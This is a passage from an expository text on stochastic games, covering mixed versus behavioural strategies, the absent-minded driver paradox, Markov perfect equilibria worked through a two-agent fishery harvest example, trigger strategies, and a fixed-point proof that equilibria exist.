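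*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits Borkar with a 1988 proof of the finite discounted case and also states the result for infinite sets of states and actions, though Laroche and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally proved the finite case. Laroche and colleagues also cover some problems without discounting and apply the result to machine learning, where a data set often comes from many versions of a program, each of which controlled some of the runs. Choosing a version at random at the start of each run is a kind of mixed strategy, so a single stationary strategy can reproduce the occupancies of the whole data set.

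Averaging two strategies is different from averaging their occupancies. The half-and-half mixture of the two plans has the average of their occupancies and earns the average of their payoffs. If agent 1 instead averages the plans' action probabilities in each state, it restrains with probability ½ in every state, which is the same as tossing a new coin each season. This strategy earns 8.64, less than either plan.

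*Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose payoff is a concave function of the occupancies instead of a weighted sum, for example because they care about the variety of their own behaviour. A mixed strategy then earns the average of its plans' payoffs, while the matching stationary strategy earns the payoff of the plans' average occupancies, which is at least as large because the function is concave. So against opponents who keep to fixed stationary strategies, such an agent never does worse by replacing a mixed strategy with the matching stationary one, and may do better.

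### Where the match ends

Strategies with equal occupancies can still produce different courses of play. Under the mixture, agent 1 takes in season 0 or never, whereas under the stationary match it restrains for ten seasons on average before it first takes. The stock is more likely to be Good under the stationary match up to season 7, and under the mixture from season 8 on. Without discounting, the payoffs would differ too. In the long run, the mixture earns 1.5 per season on average and the stationary match earns 1, because under the stationary match the stock eventually turns Bad.

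The matching strategy also depends on the discount factor γ. In this example, the probability of restraining in Good must be 1/(2 − γ), which is 2/3 at γ = 0.5 and 10/11 at γ = 0.9. It approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, because a higher γ gives more weight to later seasons, when an agent following "always restrain" would still be restraining.

The starting state and the other agents' behaviour also matter because they determine which occupancies an agent can reach, as Gemp and colleagues show. The next table gives agent 1's payoffs when one of the two changes. Agent 2 is "conditional" if it restrains in Good and takes in Bad.

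| Strategy of agent 1 | From Good, agent 2 conditional | From Bad, agent 2 conditional | From Good, agent 2 always takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss before play | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| One toss in season 0, then repeat | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| New toss each season | 8.64 | 5 | 5 |
| Restrain in Good with probability 10/11, take in Bad | 16 | 10 | 9.09 |

If the stock starts Bad and agent 2 takes in Bad, "always restrain" earns 0 forever and "always take" earns 10, so the mixture earns 5. The stationary match takes in Bad and earns 10. If agent 2 always takes and the stock starts Good, the mixture again earns 5. The stationary match earns 1/11 in the first season, because it takes with that probability, and 9 afterwards, about 9.09 in total. The history-dependent strategy of Kuhn's theorem matches the mixture in every column.

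No other stationary strategy matches it in every column either. To earn 5 starting from Bad, agent 1 must take in Bad with probability ½. Its payoff after the first season against an agent that always takes is then 0.9 · 5 = 4.5, so to earn 5 starting from Good it must also take in Good with probability ½. This is the strategy of tossing a new coin each season, which earns only 8.64 in the first column.

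### Agents without memory

An agent without memory could follow a stationary strategy. For example, a fishing company might send out a new captain every season, each with the same instructions, who sees the current stock but knows nothing about earlier seasons. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, attribute this kind of interpretation to Isbell, who in 1957 described a forgetful decision-maker as an organisation of many people with the same interests who act on different occasions.

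The company can carry out the half-and-half mixture if head office tosses a coin once and tells every captain the result. If the captains cannot be told the result, each must toss a separate coin. More generally, *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) points out that mixed strategies require an agent to coordinate its actions across information sets, which already assumes some memory. Behavioural strategies are therefore the natural choice for agents without perfect recall.

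In Kuhn's tree, a captain's information set contains all histories that end in the same state. This violates perfect recall, since the histories contain different past actions. The company can also reach the same information set several times in one play, for example if the stock is Good in two successive seasons. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness. Absentmindedness also makes the book construction fail, because an agent that looks up the same entry at every visit repeats one draw, while a behavioural strategy makes a new draw at each visit.

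An agent without memory can do better with a behavioural strategy than with any mixed one, as Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver shows. A driver on a motorway at night gets a payoff of 4 for taking the second exit, which leads home, 0 for taking the first, which leads into a dangerous area, and 1 for passing both and spending the night in a motel. The exits look the same, and at an exit the driver cannot remember whether there has been one before.

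The driver has two pure strategies. Exiting pays 0, since it always happens at the first exit, and continuing pays 1. A mixed strategy chooses between them before the trip and averages 0 and 1, so it earns at most 1. A driver who tosses a fair coin at each exit gets home with probability ¼ and reaches the motel with probability ¼, for an expected payoff of 1.25. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

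4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver can only get home by acting differently at two exits that look the same, and a new random draw at each exit makes this possible.

The advantage comes from the square in this formula. If an agent meets each information set at most once, its expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one information set, with the others fixed. The agent can then shift all the probability there to a single best action without loss. Repeating this at each information set gives a pure strategy that is at least as good. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this result, which they credit to Isbell. They also show that, conversely, in any decision problem with absentmindedness, suitable payoffs make some behavioural strategy strictly better than every pure one.

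The powers of p in the payoff rise with the number of visits. Tewolde and colleagues give an example with three look-alike exits, in which the driver earns 10 by leaving at the third and 1 by driving on past it. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is 10p²(1 − p) + p³. The best pure strategy, always continuing, earns 1, but continuing with probability 20/27 earns about 1.83. In general, finding the best behavioural strategy for such an agent means maximising a polynomial. This is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no method to be fast on all such problems. Tewolde and colleagues mention AI systems that should forget by design, such as a medical program that must delete what patients told it.

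*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. A program that chooses using only its current input lacks perfect recall, whatever the task, while a program that takes in its full history has it. Garrido-Merchán concludes that, without perfect recall, behavioural strategies are strictly weaker than mixed ones. This is correct only if the agent never meets the same information set twice, a condition Garrido-Merchán attaches to the theorem itself. The driver meets the same information set twice and gets a higher payoff from a behavioural strategy than from any mixed one.

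Piccione and Rubinstein also saw a paradox in the example. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3. At an exit, the driver should believe that it is the first one with probability 0.6, because the driver reaches the second exit only two thirds as often. If the driver now recalculates the best p with these beliefs, the answer is 1/3, not 2/3, although nothing unexpected has happened. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ but are not inconsistent.

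The disagreement is about what a driver at an exit can still change. The recalculation assumes that a new p would also apply at the other exit. If the driver decides only about the present exit and expects to follow the plan at the other, exiting has an expected payoff of 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 4 = 1.6. Continuing has an expected payoff of 0.6 · (⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · 4) + 0.4 · 1, which is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Tewolde and colleagues use an equilibrium concept of this kind, which allows an agent to depart from its strategy at one visit at a time.

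A stationary agent in a stochastic game has no need to randomise if the others also use stationary strategies, because it then knows everything that matters for its future payoffs. The absent-minded driver does need to randomise, because the two exits look the same but lead to different payoffs.

### Why Markov perfect equilibria use a new draw at every visit

In a game with several agents, randomising can matter for a different reason, because it prevents the others from predicting an agent's actions. In the coin game, agent 1 wins if the two sides match. Suppose the game repeats forever in a single state, with a prize of 1 per stage and a discount factor of 0.9. If agent 1 tosses a fair coin at every stage, each agent earns ½ per stage on average, or 5 in total, and agent 2 cannot do better. If agent 1 instead draws "always heads" or "always tails" with equal probability before play, agent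 2 knows after one stage which was drawn and shows the opposite side from then on. Agent 2 then earns 0.5 + 0.9 · 10 = 9.5 on average, which leaves 0.5 for agent 1.

The harvest example has the same weakness in a milder form. Against agent 1's half-and-half mixture, agent 2's best stationary strategy from Good is to restrain in Good and take in Bad, which earns 14.5. With memory, agent 2 can earn 14.6 by taking in season 0, which pays 3 or 1, and observing what agent 1 did. The stock is then Bad either way. If agent 1 restrained, it will always restrain, so agent 2 restrains to restore the stock and earns 18 from then on. If agent 1 took, agent 2 takes for ever and earns 10. The expected total is 2 + 0.9 · 14 = 14.6. The current state is no longer enough for agent 2 to choose its best action, because past actions reveal which plan agent 1 drew.

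The value of a mixture over plans in a given state can also change during play. Against the conditional agent 2, the mixture is worth 16 to agent 1 when the stock is Good in season 0. If the stock is Good again in season 1, agent 1 must have drawn "always restrain", and the same state is now worth 20. The value functions and Bellman equations above assign one value to each state, and in a Markov perfect equilibrium no agent can gain by changing its strategy in any state, however play arrived there. With a stationary behavioural strategy, an agent behaves the same way from a given state every time play returns to it.

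For these reasons, Deng and colleagues define the equilibrium with stationary behavioural strategies. In the harvest example, these take two probabilities per agent, while a mixture over the four plans takes three. The restriction excludes no profitable change of strategy, because against stationary opponents an agent's best pure stationary strategy does at least as well as any strategy that uses mixing or memory.

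## What a Markov perfect equilibrium requires

A Markov perfect equilibrium (MPE) is a stationary profile in which no agent can raise its value in any state by changing its own strategy. Write πⁱ for agent i's strategy, π⁻ⁱ for the strategies of all the others, and Vᵢ(s; πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) for agent i's value from state s. The profile is an MPE if

Vᵢ(s; πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; σ, π⁻ⁱ)

for every agent i, every state s and every alternative strategy σ of agent i. In an ε-approximate MPE an alternative strategy may do better, but by no more than ε from any state.

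The others' strategies are the same on both sides of the inequality, so the definition covers only changes by one agent at a time. In the harvest example, if both agents always take, each earns 10. From Good, each would earn 20 if both switched to restraint, but neither gains by switching alone, so the profile is an MPE. The inequality is not strict, so an agent in equilibrium may have other strategies that do just as well.

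Definitions differ in which alternatives σ they allow. Deng and colleagues compare πⁱ only with other stationary strategies, while Farina allows any strategy, including those that use memory or the stage number. Both conditions select the same profiles, even though Farina's covers more deviations. The proof that they do starts from a much smaller set of deviations.

### The one-step test

Suppose that agent i, in state s, takes action a once and goes back to πⁱ from the next stage on. Its expected payoff is

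Qᵢ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′),

where the payoff r and the probabilities P are averages over the others' actions in s. A profile passes the one-step test if Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ Vᵢ(s) for every agent, state and action. In the harvest example this takes eight comparisons, one for each combination of agent, state and action.

A profile that passes is an MPE. To prove this, let agent i use any strategy at all, with or without memory, while the others keep to theirs. Whatever action the agent chooses at stage t, the test gives

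E[rₜ + γVᵢ(sₜ₊₁)] ≤ E[Vᵢ(sₜ)].

Multiply this inequality by γᵗ and add up the first T stages. The terms in Vᵢ at stages 1 to T − 1 appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹rᴛ₋₁] + γᵀE[Vᵢ(sᴛ)] ≤ Vᵢ(s₀).

The values are bounded, so the term with γᵀ goes to 0 as T grows. The agent's total payoff is therefore at most Vᵢ(s₀), which is what it earns by staying with πⁱ.

Game theorists call this the one-shot deviation principle. If some strategy beat πⁱ, then changing πⁱ at finitely many stages would also produce a gain, because discounting makes the remaining stages negligible. The last of these changes is a single departure from πⁱ, so by the test the agent loses nothing by undoing it. The agent can undo the others in the same way, from last to first, until only the change at the first stage remains. That change would still have to produce a gain, which the test rules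 out. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, credits the principle to David Blackwell, who formulated it for dynamic programming in 1965, and proves it differently.

Both proofs require discounting. Suppose an agent received 1 for restraining in every season forever, and 0 otherwise. "Always take" would pass the one-step test, because restraining in a single season earns nothing, but "always restrain" would earn 1.

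The argument also works with a margin of error. If no one-step change gains more than ε, then stage t adds at most γᵗε to the gain from any other strategy, and the total gain is at most ε/(1 − γ). In the harvest example, a profile that fails the test by at most 0.01 is a 0.1-approximate MPE. The total gain can reach this bound. If an agent gives up ε at every stage of a one-state game, it gains ε by stopping once and ε/(1 − γ) by stopping for good. Deng and colleagues prove the same bound for a test in which the agent changes its action at every visit to one state instead of once.

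### Stationary best replies

Suppose a profile fails the test, so that Qᵢ(s, a) > Vᵢ(s) for some state s and action a. Let agent i take a at every visit to s and otherwise follow πⁱ. The inequality in the proof is then reversed at every stage, and it is strict whenever the current state is s. The same sum shows that the new strategy earns more than πⁱ from s and at least as much from every other state. The new strategy is stationary, so the profile is not an MPE under Deng and colleagues' definition either.

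So an agent facing stationary opponents always has a pure stationary best reply. The agent has finitely many pure stationary strategies, so at least one of them has the largest sum of values over all states. If that strategy failed the one-step test, the change just described would produce another pure stationary strategy with a larger sum. It therefore passes the test, and no strategy of any kind does better from any state.

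If an agent can gain by using memory, chance or the stage number, it can therefore gain at least as much with a pure stationary strategy, which is why the two definitions agree. A single strategy is best from every starting state, so the agent never has to give up value in one state to gain it in another.

### What "perfect" adds

Consider a profile in which both agents restrain in Good, while in Bad agent 1 restrains and agent 2 takes. Play that starts in Good stays there, and each agent earns 20. If agent 1 takes in Good, it earns 3, and agent 2 then keeps the stock Bad forever, so agent 1 earns at most 3 + 0.9 · 10 = 12. Agent 2 can do better than this after taking in Good, because agent 1 restrains in Bad. If agent 2 takes once and then always restrains, the stock recovers after one season, and agent 2 earns 3 + 0 + 0.81 · 20 = 19.2, which is still less than 20. So neither agent gains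 by changing its strategy when play starts in Good.

If the game starts in Bad, both agents could gain by deviating. Agent 1 restrains forever while agent 2 takes, so it earns 0 when it could earn 10 by taking. Agent 2 earns 10 but could earn 18 by always restraining, which would let the stock recover. The profile is therefore not an MPE, although it is a Nash equilibrium of the game that starts in Good.

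Farina's formulation averages an agent's payoff over a distribution of starting states, so this profile is an equilibrium under it if play is certain to start in Good. The two definitions agree if every state has a positive probability of being the first. An agent that falls short of its best value in one state could then raise its average by switching to a single best reply that reaches the best value in every state.

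"Perfect" has another meaning in game theory, due to Reinhard Selten. In a "trembling-hand perfect" equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply even to certain slightly mistaken versions of the others' strategies. *Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Thuijsman, Tijs and Vrieze, 1991) uses the word in this sense and proves that every finite discounted stochastic game has such an equilibrium in stationary strategies. An MPE need not meet this stronger condition.

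### Seven equilibria in the harvest example

Thuijsman and colleagues restate the one-step test in terms of one-shot games. In each state, the agents face a one-shot game whose payoffs are the current payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. A stationary profile is an equilibrium exactly if the agents' actions in every state are a Nash equilibrium of that game. If both agents always restrain, the values are 20 in Good and 18 in Bad, and agent 1's payoffs in the Good game are:

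| | Agent 2 restrains | Agent 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 restrains | 2 + 18 = 20 | 0 + 16.2 = 16.2 |
| Agent 1 takes | 3 + 16.2 = 19.2 | 1 + 16.2 = 17.2 |

In a single season, taking always gives a higher payoff. When future seasons are included, restraining is better by 0.8 if the other agent restrains, and the margin is the same in Bad. "Always restrain" is therefore an MPE. Both agents taking is also a Nash equilibrium of this table, but the entries assume that both restrain in future. If the agents took in Good and restrained in Bad, the values would fall to 5.26 and 4.74, and each agent would gain by taking in Bad as well, so this strategy is not an MPE.

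To find every MPE in which both agents use the same strategy, let each restrain with probability p in Good and q in Bad, and let D = V(Good) − V(Bad). Restraining instead of taking costs an agent exactly 1 in the current season, whatever the state and whatever the other agent does. In return, it raises the probability that the next state is Good from 0 to p, or to q if the stock is now Bad. The net gain from restraint is therefore

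0.9pD − 1 in Good and 0.9qD − 1 in Bad.

An agent restrains for certain only if the gain is at least 0, takes for certain only if it is at most 0, and randomises only if it is exactly 0. Taking in Good pays 1 + 2p on average, and taking in Bad pays 1. If agents choose their best actions,

V(Good) = 2p + 0.9 · V(Bad) + max(1, 0.9pD),
V(Bad) = 0.9 · V(Bad) + max(1, 0.9qD),

and subtracting gives D = 2p + max(1, 0.9pD) − max(1, 0.9qD). There are three cases, depending on p.

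If p = 0, then D = 1 − max(1, 0.9qD), which cannot be positive. Restraint in Bad is then worse than taking, so q = 0 and both agents always take.

If p = 1, the solutions depend on q. With q = 0, D = 2 + 0.9D − 1, so D = 10. With q = 1, D = 2 + 0.9D − 0.9D = 2. If agents randomise in Bad, the gain there must be 0, so 0.9qD = 1. Then D = 10 again and q = 1/9.

If agents randomise in Good, 0.9pD = 1. If q is below 1, restraint in Bad is no better than taking, so both maxima are 1 and D = 2p. Then 1.8p² = 1, which gives p = √5/3, about 0.745. In Bad, agents can either take for certain or choose restraint with the same probability, q = √5/3. If instead q = 1, then D = 2p + 1 − 0.9D. Combining this with 0.9pD = 1 gives 1.8p² + 0.9p = 1.9, and the positive solution is p = (√161 − 3)/12, about 0.807.

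The seven equilibria and each agent's values are:

| Probability of restraint in Good | Probability of restraint in Bad | Value from Good | Value from Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| √5/3 ≈ 0.745 | 0 | 11.49 | 10 |
| √5/3 ≈ 0.745 | √5/3 ≈ 0.745 | 11.49 | 10 |
| (√161 − 3)/12 ≈ 0.807 | 1 | 13.76 | 12.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 1/9 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 18 |

Checking the same cases with different strategies for the two agents gives no further equilibria, so these seven are the game's only MPE. Three are pure and four are mixed. Some of the equilibrium probabilities are irrational, even though all payoffs and transition probabilities are simple fractions.

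Starting from Good, the best equilibrium gives each agent twice as much as the worst. "Always restrain" is at least as good for both agents as every other equilibrium from either state, but the definition does not rule out the others. If each agent restrains with probability 1/9 when the stock is Bad, the stock recovers with probability 1/81 each season. The agents still earn no more than if they always took in Bad, because what they give up by restraining exactly offsets the expected gain from recovery.

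In the randomised equilibria, a small change in one agent's behaviour can change the other's best reply. If agent 2 takes in Bad and restrains in Good with a probability slightly above √5/3, agent 1's best reply is to restrain in Good for certain. If the probability is slightly below √5/3, agent 1's best reply in Good is to take. In the pure equilibria each agent strictly prefers its equilibrium actions, so small changes in the other's behaviour do not change its best reply.

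The six equilibria with some restraint exist only if the discount factor is at least ½ and the agents don't know which season is the last. Below ½, always taking is the only MPE. If the agents knew which season was the last, both would take in it and earn 1 from either state. A Good stock would then be worth no more than a Bad one at the start of that season, so neither agent would show restraint in the season before, and so on back to the first.

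Under Maskin and Tirole's definition of the payoff-relevant state, Good and Bad count as a single state in this example, so only the three equilibria that use the same probabilities in both are Markov perfect. Under either definition, agents can earn 10 in one equilibrium even though another would give them 20.

Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, cite proofs that finite discounted stochastic games have, for almost all payoffs, a finite and odd number of MPE. They also cite a model of price competition that can have hundreds of millions of equilibria. In their own model, two firms each enter and leave a market at random moments, so they never move at the same time. They searched for equilibria at more than 100 million parameter settings and usually found only one at each. Multiple equilibria were more common where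 the market could not profitably support both firms. Among such settings with standard discount rates and moves that were not too rare, 16 percent had more than one equilibrium.

When a game had several equilibria, Blevins and Jeong typically found two stable ones that differ only in which firm plays which role, and an unstable one in which the firms behave alike. In simulations, an estimation method that assumed a single equilibrium sometimes settled on the unstable one even though the data came from a stable one. The predicted effect of a policy such as an entry subsidy can also depend on which equilibrium the firms play.

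In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly train AI systems against a world that does not respond, whereas deployed systems act among people, institutions and other systems that adapt to them, as in a stochastic game. The choice among equilibria is central to their account, and they define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids harmful ones. In the harvest example, an agent trained only against partners that always take would learn to take, and two such agents starting from Good would earn half of what they would in the best equilibrium.

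### Subgame perfection and the trigger rule

There are many more equilibria when agents' strategies can depend on the past. A profile of history-dependent strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game after every history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Maskin and Tirole explain that this excludes empty threats, which an agent would not want to carry out if the occasion arose.

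Every MPE is subgame perfect, as Thuijsman and colleagues observe. After any history, the remaining game is the same as the game that starts in the current state, apart from payoffs already earned and a constant discount factor. In an MPE, no agent can gain by deviating from that state onward, even with a strategy that depends on the history. A subgame perfect equilibrium need not be an MPE, because it may prescribe different behaviour after two histories that end in the same state.

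If the stock in the harvest example always stays in the Good state, the example becomes a repeated game with one state, and a stationary strategy is a single probability of restraint. The next state is the same whatever the agents do, and taking gives a payoff 1 higher in the current season, so both agents always take in the only MPE. Each agent's payoff is then 10.

The trigger rule does better, but the version given earlier, "restrain until the other takes, then take for ever", is not subgame perfect. Suppose both agents follow it and agent 1 takes once by mistake. Agent 2 then takes for ever. Agent 1's rule still prescribes restraint in the next season, because agent 2 has not yet taken, so agent 1 earns 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9 when it could earn 10 by taking. The repaired rule is "restrain until either agent has taken, then take for ever". If nobody has taken, restraining earns 20 and taking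 earns 3 + 0.9 · 10 = 12. If someone has taken, both take, and an agent that restrains for a season earns 9 instead of 10. No agent gains by deviating after any history, so the repaired rule is subgame perfect at γ = 0.9, as it is for any discount factor of at least ½.

The trigger rule is one of a very large number of subgame perfect equilibria in this game. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved the folk theorem for subgame perfect equilibria in 1986. In a two-agent repeated game, consider any pair of average payoffs that the agents can reach together and that gives each of them more than it could secure if the other tried to keep its payoff low. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, some subgame perfect equilibrium yields those payoffs. In the fishing game an agent can always secure 1 per season by taking, so sufficiently patient agents could sustain mutual restraint, with 2 each,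 or an arrangement in which agent 1 takes alone in every fourth season, with averages of 2.25 and 1.5.

Economists developed MPE because dynamic games have so many equilibria. Course notes from MIT (2017) call it a "drastic refinement" of subgame perfection. The repeated fishing game, for example, has only one MPE.

In the harvest example, the profile "restrain in Good, take in Bad" gives the same payoffs as the trigger rule, 20 for restraining and 12 for taking. It is stationary because it depends only on the current stock, and if play starts in Good, a Bad stock means that someone has taken. "Always restrain" does not need this information. Taking lowers the taker's later payoff by making the stock Bad next season, even if the other agent keeps restraining. An MPE can therefore support cooperation if current actions change the state that agents face later.

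### The case for the Markov restriction

Maskin and Tirole give several practical reasons for studying only Markov equilibria. Having fewer equilibria makes predictions sharper, and economists can see the effect of a state variable more clearly when only payoff-relevant variables influence behaviour. Markov models have fewer parameters, so they are easier to estimate and simulate. Researchers can also test the restriction, statistically or in experiments, and drop it where it fails. The restriction sharpens predictions in the repeated fishing game, but less so in the harvest example, which still has seven equilibria.

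Maskin and Tirole also defend Markov strategies on principle, because they are the simplest strategies consistent with rational behaviour, depending on as few variables as possible. Markov strategies also ignore past events that don't affect the rest of the game. In the repeated fishing game, the agents face exactly the same game after someone has taken as they did at the start, yet under the trigger rule they restrain at the start and take afterwards. Maskin and Tirole hold that agents should play equivalent games in the same way, and note that John Harsanyi and Selten considered a similar condition indispensable for a theory of which equilibrium rational agents would select.

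A defender of trigger rules could answer that the two situations differ in a way that matters, because the agents have learned something about each other's conduct. But in the model, that conduct affects future payoffs only if agents choose to react to it, and the principle does not determine whether they will.

Bhaskar and colleagues found that principled reasons of this kind were limited, and looked for one in the fragility of other equilibria. They assume that agents move one at a time and that at most one agent can see far into the past. They also require an equilibrium to survive small misspecifications of the game. If each agent privately observes a tiny random payoff shock before acting, the game with these shocks must have an equilibrium close to the original one. Under these conditions, only Markov equilibria survive.

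In their market example, an established firm fights or accommodates each entrant, and it earns more in that period by accommodating. Each entrant sees only the previous period's outcome. Without shocks, the established firm can fight half of the time whatever has happened before, which leaves every entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. Entrants can then enter more often after an accommodation than after a fight. If the difference is just right, the established firm is also indifferent between fighting and accommodating, and the threat of fighting deters some or all entry.

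Small shocks destroy this arrangement because they leave the established firm almost never exactly indifferent. The next entrant will see only the present outcome, so earlier events don't affect the firm's payoffs, and the firm responds the same way whatever the history. An entrant therefore expects the same response after a fight as after an accommodation, and has no reason to treat the two differently. If the shocks are small enough, the firm always accommodates and entrants always enter, which is also the Markov outcome.

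The result does not extend to agents who move at the same time. In the repeated fishing game, agents can follow the rule "restrain in the first season; after that, restrain if both agents restrained last season, and take otherwise". This rule produces the same play as the repaired trigger rule and needs only one season of memory. An agent that departs from it loses 8 while the agents cooperate and 1 after cooperation has broken down. Shocks much smaller than these losses do not change anyone's choice, so the rule survives them even though it is not Markov. Bhaskar and colleagues give a similar example with simultaneous entry and fighting. They explain that two agents who move at the same time can each condition on the past because the other does too.

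### Cooperation, punishment and reputation

The main objection to the restriction is that people and firms often cooperate because they expect others to remember how they behaved. In the repeated fishing game, MPE rules out all such cooperation and leaves each agent with half of what the trigger rule provides. An economist who assumes Markov strategies may therefore conclude that two firms cannot collude when they can do so by punishing price cuts.

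The modeller can add past conduct to the state, which makes the repaired trigger rule stationary and, by the calculation above, an MPE. But this defeats much of the purpose of the Markov restriction because, as critics have pointed out, almost any strategy can count as Markov with enough extra states. Under Maskin and Tirole's definition, adding the record of past conduct makes no difference, so the trigger rule is still excluded.

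Bhaskar and colleagues take a position between these two. In their entry game, adding the previous period's outcome to the state makes the entry-deterring equilibria Markov, but shocks that do not depend on that outcome still eliminate them. If the state instead permanently records whether the established firm has ever accommodated an entrant, a trigger equilibrium survives the shocks. On their account, the important factor is how much of the past the agents can observe.

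Maskin and Tirole's reply to Rubinstein already allows for reputation in a narrower sense, since agents who are unsure of each other's preferences may act on what they have learned from past behavior. This covers a firm that fights entrants to look tough, but not the trigger rule between agents who know each other's payoffs exactly.

Maskin and Tirole also claim less for the restriction than the objection assumes. They regard Markov behaviour as the opposite extreme from strategies in which agents react to an event only because others do, and they consider the two equally worth studying. On this view, comparing the MPE with the best subgame perfect equilibrium measures how much the agents gain from memory and punishment, which is 10 per agent in the repeated fishing game.

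Some evidence also suggests that cooperation based on memory can break down when agents see each other's actions imperfectly. Bhaskar and colleagues cite results by Mailath and Morris that strategies with unlimited memory can stop being equilibria once each agent observes the others with small private errors. They also cite Peski's work on repeated games in which agents receive rich private signals and distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. Under Peski's conditions, every equilibrium is a sequence of one-shot equilibria, so the agents in the fishing game would always take.

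Bhaskar and colleagues therefore consider Markov behaviour plausible for decisions about investment, entry and exit. Firms usually make these decisions one after another, and their competitors can see them. Managers also come and go, which limits how far back anyone remembers. They find the Markov assumption less compelling for price competition, where firms choose at nearly the same time and without seeing each other's choices.

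## Why an equilibrium exists in finite games

The harvest example has seven Markov perfect equilibria, but the coin game has none in pure strategies. If agents may randomise, every discounted stochastic game with finitely many agents, states and actions has at least one MPE. Fink (1964) proved this in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, as did Takahashi (1964) in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*.

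The proof has to work with stationary behavioural strategies because Nash's theorem for one-shot games doesn't give this result directly. Suppose each player's choice of a pure stationary strategy is a single move in a large one-shot game, whose payoffs are the discounted totals from some starting state. That game is finite, so it has a Nash equilibrium, but in general the equilibrium consists of mixtures over plans, which an opponent with memory can exploit, as in the repeated coin game.

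### A map from profiles to profiles

A short modern proof adapts a construction that Nash used for one-shot games. Take any stationary profile π and compute the values Vᵢ(s) and the one-step payoffs Qᵢ(s, a), which agent i gets by taking action a once in state s and then returning to πⁱ. Let

gᵢ(s, a) = max(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s))

be the gain from that change, counted as 0 if the change would lower the agent's payoff. The map f turns π into a new profile with the probabilities

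f(π)ⁱ(a | s) = [πⁱ(a | s) + gᵢ(s, a)] / [1 + Σ_b gᵢ(s, b)].

The numerator raises the probability of each action by its gain, and the denominator rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The map does this for all agents and states at once, using the values of the old profile.

Suppose both agents in the harvest example toss a fair coin in each state to decide whether to restrain or take. The values are then 8.25 in Good and 7.25 in Bad. If an agent restrains for one season, it reaches Good with probability ½, so the discounted value of its next state is 0.9 · 7.75 = 6.975. If it takes, it moves to Bad for certain, and the discounted value is 0.9 · 7.25 = 6.525.

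| State | Action | Expected payoff now | One-step payoff Q | Q minus current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | restrain | 1 | 7.975 | −0.275 |
| Good | take | 2 | 8.525 | 0.275 |
| Bad | restrain | 0 | 6.975 | −0.275 |
| Bad | take | 1 | 7.525 | 0.275 |

Taking gains 0.275 in each state, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.775/1.275, or about 0.608, and the probability of restraint falls to 0.5/1.275, or about 0.392. Applying the map again lowers the probability of restraint to about 0.306, and with repeated application the profiles approach "always take". If both agents instead start by restraining with probability 0.8 in both states, the map raises this to about 0.806, and the profiles approach "always restrain".

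### Why the map has a fixed point

A fixed point of f is a profile that f leaves unchanged. f has one by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a compact convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. In finitely many dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary, and convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

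In one dimension, the theorem holds because a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] into itself cannot lie below 0 at the left end or above 1 at the right end, so its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere. The harvest example contains such a function. If both agents restrain with the same probability p in both states, the gains are the same for both agents in both states, so f maps p to a single probability that again applies to both agents in both states. The graph of this function meets the diagonal at 0, √5/3 and 1, which are the three equilibria in which the agents ignore the stock.

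An agent's probability distributions over its actions in one state form a simplex, which is a line segment if there are two actions and a triangle if there are three. A stationary profile consists of one point from the simplex for each agent and state. The set of stationary profiles is therefore the product of these simplices, which is compact and convex. In the harvest example, it is a product of four line segments, a four-dimensional cube.

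The map f is continuous because each step of its calculation is. The expected payoffs and the transition matrix P are sums of products of the agents' probabilities, so they vary continuously with π. The values are V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, and a matrix inverse varies continuously wherever it exists, which discounting guarantees for every profile. The one-step payoffs depend continuously on the values. Replacing negative gains with 0 does not create a jump, and the denominator of f is always at least 1. Brouwer's theorem therefore applies, and f has a fixed point.

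It remains to show that the fixed points are exactly the MPE. If π is an MPE, no one-step change produces a gain, so every gᵢ(s, a) is 0 and f leaves π unchanged. For the converse, let π be a fixed point and let G be the sum of agent i's gains in state s. Multiplying out the formula for f gives

πⁱ(a | s) · G = gᵢ(s, a) for every action a.

The value Vᵢ(s) is the average of the one-step payoffs, weighted by the probabilities πⁱ(a | s). The actions the agent uses cannot all have payoffs above this average, so at least one action with positive probability has a gain of 0. For that action the right-hand side is 0, and since its probability is positive, G must be 0. Therefore no action in any state has a positive gain, so π passes the one-step test and is an MPE.

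The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but does not give a reliable way to find one. In the coin game, suppose agent 1 shows heads with probability 0.51 and agent 2 with probability 0.5. Applying f once leaves agent 1 at 0.51 and moves agent 2 to about 0.495, so the pair is further from the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, each application of f increases the distance by about 12 percent.

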